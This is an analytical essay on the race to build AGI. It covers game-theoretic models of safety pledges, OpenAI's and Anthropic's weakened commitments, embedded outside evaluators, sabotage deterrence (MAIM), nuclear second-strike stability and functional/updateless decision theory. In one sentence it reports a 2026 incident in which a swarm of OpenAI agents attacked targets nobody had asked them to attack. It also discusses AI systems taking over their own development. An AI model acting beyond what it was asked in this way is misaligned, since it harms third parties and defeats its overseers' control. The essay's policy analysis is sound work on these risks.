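When the chance of disaster is 20%, both developers earn more if both take risks than if both play safe. At 50%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 90%, playing safe is the better choice against a rival that is equally likely to play safe or take risks. The boundaries between these three cases are at about 33% and 78%.

Punishing all risk-taking helps in the middle zone but makes both developers worse off in the low-risk zone, and a regulator may not know which zone the race is in. Han and colleagues point out that the risks of a new technology often become clear only once the technology is hard to control.

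They therefore let the developers decide whether to be bound. Before the race, each can pledge to act safely in every round, but the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a developer pledges and then takes risks, either its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows it down. A partner that punishes the other also slows itself down.

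Han and colleagues then work out which strategies spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the risk is low, most players refuse to pledge and take risks. At intermediate risk, most pledge, keep their word and punish cheats. When the risk is high, most play safe without a pledge. Without the option to pledge, punishment that is effective and does little harm to the punisher suppresses risk-taking across much of the low-risk range, where both players would have been better off taking risks. If punishing does the punisher a lot of harm, it fails to stop risk-taking in much of the intermediate range.

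The pledge works because developers that keep it act safely only with a partner that has also pledged, and take risks against any that has not. At a 50% chance of disaster, a developer that refuses to pledge therefore gets a payoff of 38.5, whereas two that pledge and keep their word get 51 each, minus a small deduction for pledging. A cheat, which pledges and then takes risks anyway, would get 76.2 if nobody punished it. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe developer. If the punisher also loses all of its own speed, some cheats survive.

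The argument for letting developers refuse is weaker for AGI than for ordinary products. In the model, a disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own gains, but an uncontrolled AGI could harm the developers that had pledged and everyone else. Risk-taking that benefits both racers might therefore be very bad for the public. The model's players also learn what works by watching many races, but there may be only one race to AGI.

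The model assumes that others notice every breach and can slow down whoever commits it. Han and colleagues suggest enforcing pledges through legal contracts and damage to the violator's public reputation. Either might work between two companies in one country, but it is much less clear who could halve the speed of a state project.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made one of the strongest promises in the industry in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

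The promise would have taken effect just when OpenAI was losing the race, which is when a company would most want to break it. OpenAI later cited the promise as a reason to trust the company, listing it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* with a cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. But only OpenAI could decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI or had the right values, and the Charter contains no penalty for getting this wrong.

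The cap on returns came under pressure first. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* describes a late 2024 funding round whose investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI reached its agreement to restructure a year later.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that left out the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he reserves the right to change the principles as long as OpenAI is open about when, how and why.

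It would be hard to prove that OpenAI has broken the original promise, because the promise's condition may never have been met. By September 2026, the technology critic Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the AI race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). But it was up to OpenAI to decide whether Anthropic was a value-aligned project with an even chance of reaching AGI in two years, and OpenAI had every reason to say no.

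### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out safeguards that the company must introduce as its models become more capable. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called it the first policy of its kind and welcomed similar commitments from more than 16 companies, but said that governments needed to enforce transparency about these plans.

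In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

A reasonable argument for the change is that the old pledge did not depend on what rivals did, which is a weakness in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A promise to pause if others paused would have solved that problem. A rule of pausing only with a comfortable lead doesn't, because two companies that both followed it would never pause while they were nearly level, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

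Anthropic was free to make this change because it had written the policy itself. Amodei maintains that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less impressed, and writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes does not. Both descriptions fit a company that decides case by case, and a rival can't safely base its plans on what such a company will do.

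### Inspectors inside the companies

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on the whole industry to slow down. He gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, the site of an open letter from July 2026.

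Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and did so without waiting for anyone else. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

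Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little to reassure a rival, since a company could still use those capabilities internally.

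Evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious damage inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot check these procedures.

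Anthropic has partly followed through. In October, it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its risk assessment results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less clearly independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

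OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this and considers the assessors credible, but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later, weaker pledge it had made at the White House, without mentioning Altman's. Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a first stage.

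OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to reproduce a CNBC report. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

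Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator can check that a company is following its own policy, but if the company can rewrite that policy, it can slow down less without breaking any rule. Evaluators would do more to restrain a race if the companies had first agreed on a pace for them to check.

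By the end of November, both companies had made proposals of this kind. Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes industry-wide standards that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it.

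OpenAI also pointed out that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position. The pause is better evidence than a promise because, in the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that gives up ground for safety is less likely to be the type that never stops. But OpenAI paused to work on its own safety and security. It hasn't shown that it would stop because a rival had stopped, as a conditional agreement would require.

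Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader would benefit if everyone slowed down and kept their current position, and competitors might refuse for that reason. This is a good argument for letting a government set the pace. Amodei's proposals could still bind Anthropic, since a law would apply to the company whatever its motives for requesting it.

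### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far preferred promises to laws. In late September 2026, the leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". Tom's Guide observes that they keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since taken on evaluators, so they can claim to have kept this promise, but it was easy to keep because the accord let them decide how much access to give.

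In the same month, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, and CSET notes that the United States benefited from the one it established with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a hotline only speeds up communication. It adds no penalty for breaking a promise, so a government that used it to promise a slowdown would be no more bound to follow through than before.

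Neither government seemed ready to make such a promise. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese suspicion is understandable given what Amodei was offering. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the US and its allies, and supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In November he again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to slow down. The US could offer to relax them in return for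 a pause it could verify, although this would weaken its position if China then cheated.

Amodei's conditions also make a full stop unlikely. He wrote in November that he still considered pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met, just as OpenAI would judge when its Charter's promise applied.

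### Committing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future. People can insure a house against lightning before it strikes but not afterwards. Similarly, two states might agree to share power while either could still win the race, but a state that has already won has no reason to share.

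In Forethought's example, the US and China each expect that one of them will gain a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both states are cautious, and value every tenfold increase in resources equally. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much to each as 100 units for certain, so both would much rather have 5,000 each. The same assumptions show how the room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer:

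| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The US would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. This suggests there is no great hurry, provided the states agree on the odds. If each privately gave itself a 95% chance, each would demand at least 6,310 units and no deal would be possible.

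The result also depends on how cautious the states are. A state that cared equally about every extra unit would value an even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than half the total, so it would gain nothing by sharing. A leader who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything may be closer to this kind of state than to a cautious one.

Such a deal would divide resources without directly slowing anyone down, but it could make a slowdown easier because a state with a guaranteed share would lose less by coming second. Forethought admits that enforcement is the main difficulty. It considers several remedies, including a jointly built enforcement body and AI systems that would hold each side to the terms, and is "more hopeful than not" that some combination could work. Rivals would also need a way to trust such systems, which is a separate problem.

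The case for waiting is that people may sign away something important before they understand it. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Leaders who bargained over the resources of a future with AGI might make a similar mistake, and they would also have to rely on untested monitoring.

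A pause can also come too early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes an extra year or two now would be far more useful. But Han and colleagues warn that by the time the risks of a technology are clear, it may be too late to control it. The pacing model in the previous section gives another reason not to wait too long, since its firms lose interest in pausing once capabilities are far enough ahead of safety.

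One compromise is to sign early and renegotiate later. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought notes that an AI agreement with an end date could break down if each side raced to be the stronger one when it expired.

The worry about unwise early deals applies mainly to permanent ones. A temporary slowdown gives up much less, and the parties can end it if they find they misjudged the risks. Early agreements on inspection are even easier to justify, because they commit nobody to a particular pace and give both sides time to find out whether the inspections work. An early promise to give up the race needs a way to enforce it. OpenAI could easily make such a promise in 2018, when nobody knew who would lead, but nothing held the company to it once it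 had far more to lose.

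## Can threats of sabotage or retaliation hold a rival back?

Threats of sabotage could probably slow a rival's AGI project, but they would work best against a visible, undefended one. They are attractive because a state that can wreck its rival's data centres doesn't have to trust the rival's promises or rely on a court. But the rival has to believe that the state would attack, and an attack could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

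### Why a rising power cannot reassure its rival

In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon used the commitment problem to explain why a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger. The rising state cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength, so the two can go to war even if neither has misjudged the other.

To apply this to AGI, suppose that state A will soon have it and state B will not. They are dividing resources worth 100, but they can divide only 10 today and must wait until A has AGI to divide the other 90. If B attacks today, it has a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 15 from the fighting. B therefore expects 25 from war, and A expects 45. Peace would avoid the combined loss of 30, so both would do better under a deal that gave B 35 and A 65.

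But A can hand over only 10 today, and B would have to wait for the other 25 until A had AGI. By then, B might have just a 5% chance of winning a war. It would gain 4.5 on average from fighting over the remaining 90 but lose 15 in doing so, so A could safely keep all 90. B therefore attacks now, because it expects 25 from attacking and at most 10 from waiting.

B would not attack if it were sure of keeping some bargaining power. If a surviving nuclear arsenal let B insist on 20 of the later 90, A could offer it up to 30 in total, which is better than war. Sabotage could also spare B the choice between war and submission, because it might stop A from getting AGI.

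In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. He adds that China might not want to attack. It could instead let the United States do the pioneering work, steal the results and try to make better use of them.

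### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks on data centres, and they recommend ways to make that situation more stable.

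The clearest proposed trigger for sabotage or retaliation is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from research in which AI merely assists people. A recursion might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before anyone could catch up. It might also produce a system that nobody controlled, so even allies of the state running it would have reason to worry.

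Rivals would respond in steps, first spying on the project, then launching cyberattacks if it continued, and in the extreme case firing missiles at its data centres. Each step would show growing alarm and a willingness to go further, while leaving the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think such threats are already credible because AI projects are easy to attack. The data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would rather spend the time and money on the race. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology. A government could therefore have the means of sabotage ready before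 its leaders had decided what to do about superintelligence.

To make the arrangement safer, MAIM's proponents want states to discuss their red lines, allow inspections and avoid hardening their projects in ways that would alarm others. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

### Seeing the trigger in time

A state can't respond to a recursion it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold's critique *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that counting chips and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms can matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it said advances in algorithms had made the model cost much less than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised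 them.

A state might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what turns out to be a harmless national cloud computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Since missing one could mean permanent defeat, a nervous government might prefer to attack too early. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

Rivals may also have little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that if this proves too optimistic, states could agree on an earlier red line. But crossing an earlier line would be harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial research. Amodei says AI already speeds up AI research, and there may be no obvious moment when assistance becomes autonomy. A developer could approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Wildeford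 and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem".

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, whereas a company might automate its research without any outward sign. Other states may also have left the grid alone for reasons unrelated to the threat.

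Inspections would help more than clever wording. An evaluator working inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow, could see how much of the research was being done by AI systems. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report, and an inspector from a rival state might steal secrets. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, considers this period of uncertainty more dangerous than AGI itself and suggests that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Openness seems more useful than speed, since a faster race would also leave less time to check a worrying report.

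### Risking war over an ambiguous advance

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider what its rival would do in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that in its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage, which would make an attack harder to justify.

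Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on the danger of war. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of preventing the rival from gaining dominance and a 10% chance of starting a war. If war would be as bad for the attacker as being dominated, the attack is worthwhile when the attacker thinks it at least 20% likely that the rival is about to gain dominance. If war would be five times as bad, the attacker would only break even if it were certain the rival was about to gain dominance. A quieter attack might have a 20% chance of success and a 1% chance of starting a war. Even with war five times as bad as being dominated, that attack would be worthwhile if the attacker thought the rival at least 25% likely to be about to gain dominance.

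Threats of quiet sabotage are therefore easier to believe than threats of missile strikes. Mueller's chapter makes the related point that some attacks will be too subtle or too limited to provoke a nuclear response, though nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies. An attacker also risks less if its victim can't tell who did it. But Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage, so the attacks a state can credibly threaten may be only those its rival can easily survive.

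Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. They also argue that the danger of war, which critics blame on MAIM, comes from the race. This is partly fair, since a frightened state might attack even if no one had named the policy. But MAIM's supporters still have to show that it makes war less likely overall, and teaching governments to see sabotage as a legitimate response could make some attacks more likely.

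The leading state could also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might commit in advance to massive retaliation against any saboteur. Mueller sees several difficulties with such threats. Equal retaliation may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects if the leader's were damaged too. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which the rival would find harder to believe. An explicit red line makes the threat more credible, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go. Leaders also like to keep their options open, and Mueller says that American and Russian leaders have many times failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

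### How long sabotage would hold a project back

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work for long. The victim could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere, and a determined military project might move underground. They don't estimate how long rebuilding or moving would take. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, but this is also a rough judgement.

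How long a saboteur must delay a rival depends on the size of the rival's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. Six months of disruption would erase that lead, and stealing the leader's model might erase it without destroying anything. The same delay might achieve much less against a rival in the middle of recursive self-improvement.

Sabotage is also likely to become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary because AI hardware and algorithms keep improving. If a future project needs fewer chips, it will be easier to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may last only some years, and hope states will use the time to set up a system of inspections.

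Even a reliable threat of sabotage might not persuade a rival to stop. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. If it continues, it has a chance of escaping sabotage. Suppose success is worth 100, racing costs 10, and sabotage would defeat the project 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 10 on average, and stopping is worth 0. The threat deters only if sabotage is nearly certain to work or brings further punishment.

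Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races on, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. These are reasonable arguments that MAIM could slow a rival down, but weaker arguments that the rival would choose to stop.

The proposal also conflicts with the usual military advice to protect whatever an enemy might attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

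Resilience could have opposite effects depending on what a state protects. If A makes its AGI project impossible to sabotage, B must again choose between war and submission. If B makes its own society and armed forces able to withstand A's AGI, it has less to fear from waiting. A policy that did both might discourage small attacks while making a large one more tempting. Leaving the American AI industry open to attack would not be simple either, because private companies own most of it and would have to cooperate.

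### Striking before the harm

Nuclear retaliation and MAIM differ in what they ask of the state that makes the threat.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | Signs that a rival is about to gain dominance |
| When it happens | After the harm | Before the harm |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, with a risk of wider war |
| What the threatener gains by following through | Nothing that undoes the attack | A chance to avoid being dominated |

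A state that has already suffered a nuclear attack can't save itself by retaliating, so its enemy may wonder whether it would. Whether retaliation could still be rational depends on one's decision theory. Sabotage, by contrast, might prevent the harm, so the state has an ordinary reason to carry it out. MAIM therefore needs less precommitment than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American attempts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, which didn't depend on Iran attacking first.

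Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work, among them a clear red line, certainty about who attacked, and forces that survive to retaliate. They argue that MAIM meets none of them as well as MAD does. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that several of the conditions matter only for retaliation. A state doesn't need forces that survive an attack if it acts before one, and sabotage can slow a project even if nobody knows who did it.

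That is right as far as slowing the project goes. But for a threat to change a rival's behaviour, the rival has to have heard of it, and has to know whose demands to meet and who will leave it alone if it complies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone the message hasn't reached.

A state that acts early must rely on a forecast. A government that waits for a nuclear attack may be deceived by a false alarm, but it knows what kind of event it is looking for. Under MAIM, it would have to judge what a rival's research would lead to, and if it destroyed a project, it could never be certain whether that project would have succeeded.

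### What makes nuclear retaliation possible

A state can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. States secure it by hiding submarines at sea, moving launchers around by road, keeping bombers in the air and burying weapons deep underground. They also need communications that would still work after an attack. Without these protections, an enemy could destroy the weapons first, and the leaders' determination to use them would make no difference.

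In his chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon argues, following Schelling, that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States. An AGI that made a country enormously rich would not by itself change this. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

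### Could an AI lead destroy that capability?

Hendrycks and Khoja believe a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. It could try to find and destroy every enemy weapon, disable the systems that control them, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks none of these is likely to work against a state that has arranged its forces well.

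A successful first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it in real conditions. If an attacker had to destroy 100 launchers and had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independent of the others, it would have about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Better sensors would help the attacker, but the defender could add decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible even for a very powerful computer.

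A cyberattack is a more serious worry because a single flaw might disable many weapons at once. Fearon would disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly and strengthen the encryption of any radio links they still need. He also expects any damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state that feared missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance or use hypersonic missiles that change course. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was concerned about American missile defences.

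The two sides disagree most about timing. Hendrycks and Khoja think any particular weapon matters less than the ability to develop new ones faster than anyone else. Several of Fearon's countermeasures would take years to build, and an opponent might gain a decisive lead before they were ready. Fearon points out that the attacker would face delays too, since a new design must be manufactured and tested, and soldiers must be trained to use it. His case is convincing for a state with many well-hidden weapons and time to adapt, but less so for one with a small arsenal that learned of its rival's breakthrough late.

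Fearon concludes that fear of a rival reaching AGI first doesn't justify preventive attacks. If he is right, B in the earlier example keeps its bargaining power after A has AGI, so B has much less reason to sabotage A's project. B might still want to stop a recursion that could escape everyone's control, since an AI with no cities to lose would have no obvious reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

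If he is wrong, B has to act before A's AGI is ready, because afterwards B would have nothing left to threaten A with. B might also act early because it mistakenly believed he was wrong. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. Such a state would be safer if it could test its second-strike capability against the best available AI and fix any weaknesses it found, but a rival might mistake those preparations for plans to attack.

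## Would an agent using functional or updateless decision theory follow through?

An agent using functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT) would follow through on a promise or threat if doing so was part of the policy that looked best in advance. It would not need a contract or a doomsday machine to make it do so. But a policy of following through usually looks best only if others can predict the agent fairly well. Many philosophers also think an agent would be making a mistake if it followed through when doing so left it worse off.

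### Keeping a promise

The usual example of a promise comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the hitchhiker can pay only on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) assumes that dying is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

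An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. Once a hitchhiker using CDT has reached the city, paying would cost it $1,000 and achieve nothing, so it refuses. It can foresee this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there. It would gladly have signed a contract that forced it to pay, had one been available.

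Formally, a CDT agent picks the act *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

Here E is the expected value, *V* is how good the outcome is for the agent, and *x* is what the agent has observed. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets the act to *a* and changes only what the act would cause. Paying doesn't cause the driver's earlier decision, so the agent treats that decision as fixed.

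An FDT agent picks the *a* that maximises

E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of an agent's decision procedure when the agent has beliefs *P* and a map *G* of what depends on what, and observes *x*. The agent asks what would happen if the procedure gave a different output everywhere that someone runs it or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. They call this kind of connection "subjunctive dependence". A driver who can tell what the hitchhiker will do has, in effect, run the hitchhiker's decision procedure.

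The formula also leaves out the condition Obs = *x*, so even in the city the agent takes into account the possibility that the driver left it in the desert. It pays because paying has the smaller average loss. If its procedure outputs "pay", it has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying because the driver misjudged it, an average loss of $10,990. If the output is "refuse", it has a 99% chance of dying, an average loss of $990,000.

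The same reasoning applies to a developer that promises to stop if its rival does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, once the rival has stopped, the developer gets 3 by keeping its promise and 4 by breaking it. Suppose the rival stops only if it predicts that the developer will keep its word, and that otherwise both race and get 2. If the prediction is right with probability *q*, a policy of keeping the promise has an expected payoff of 2 + *q*, and a policy of breaking it has an expected payoff of 4 − 2*q*. An FDT developer would keep its promise if *q* is above two thirds, while a CDT developer would break it however accurate the prediction is.

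### Paying for a prize that never came

Unlike the hitchhiker, the agent in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov, is asked to pay despite having received nothing. In LessWrong's version, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

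A CDT agent refuses to pay the $100 because paying would gain it nothing. If asked before the toss, it would have wanted to be an agent that pays, since paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. Nesov points out that it could then have signed a contract penalising itself for refusing. But it hears about the game only after the toss, when it is too late for a contract, so only its way of reasoning can make it pay.

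UDT began as an attempt to deal with problems like this. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines the agent as a program that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs the agent somewhere inside it. The agent returns the *Y* that maximises

Σ *P*ʏ(*E*₁, *E*₂, …) × *U*(*E*₁, *E*₂, …).

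Each *E* is a possible history of one of the worlds the agent cares about, *U* is how much it values those histories, and *P*ʏ is how likely it thinks they are if its program returns *Y* on input *X*. The agent never uses *X* to rule out the worlds where the coin landed heads, so it pays. With these sums, paying is better even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. An FDT agent using the formula above would also pay, because its beliefs still include the heads case.

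An updateless agent can still learn from experience. MacAskill, a philosopher and critic of FDT, gives the example of someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches but has since discovered they prefer hummus. He argues that judging by their earlier beliefs would mean choosing avocado. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, a defender of these theories, replies that the best plan in advance is to eat whichever sandwich they turn out to like. UDT and ordinary updating lead to different choices only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

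### Choosing an act or a whole policy

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. The two give the same answers in the cases above, but they represent the link between the agent and its predictors differently. FDT requires a map of what depends on what, while Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" about the consequences of each output. Neither theory explains how to obtain the map or the intuition.

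Another difference is what the agent chooses. In Dai's original rule and in the FDT formula, the agent chooses one output for the input it has received. In a later version, UDT1.1, it chooses a policy for every possible input at once and then looks up what the policy prescribes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as choosing the policy *f* that maximises

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

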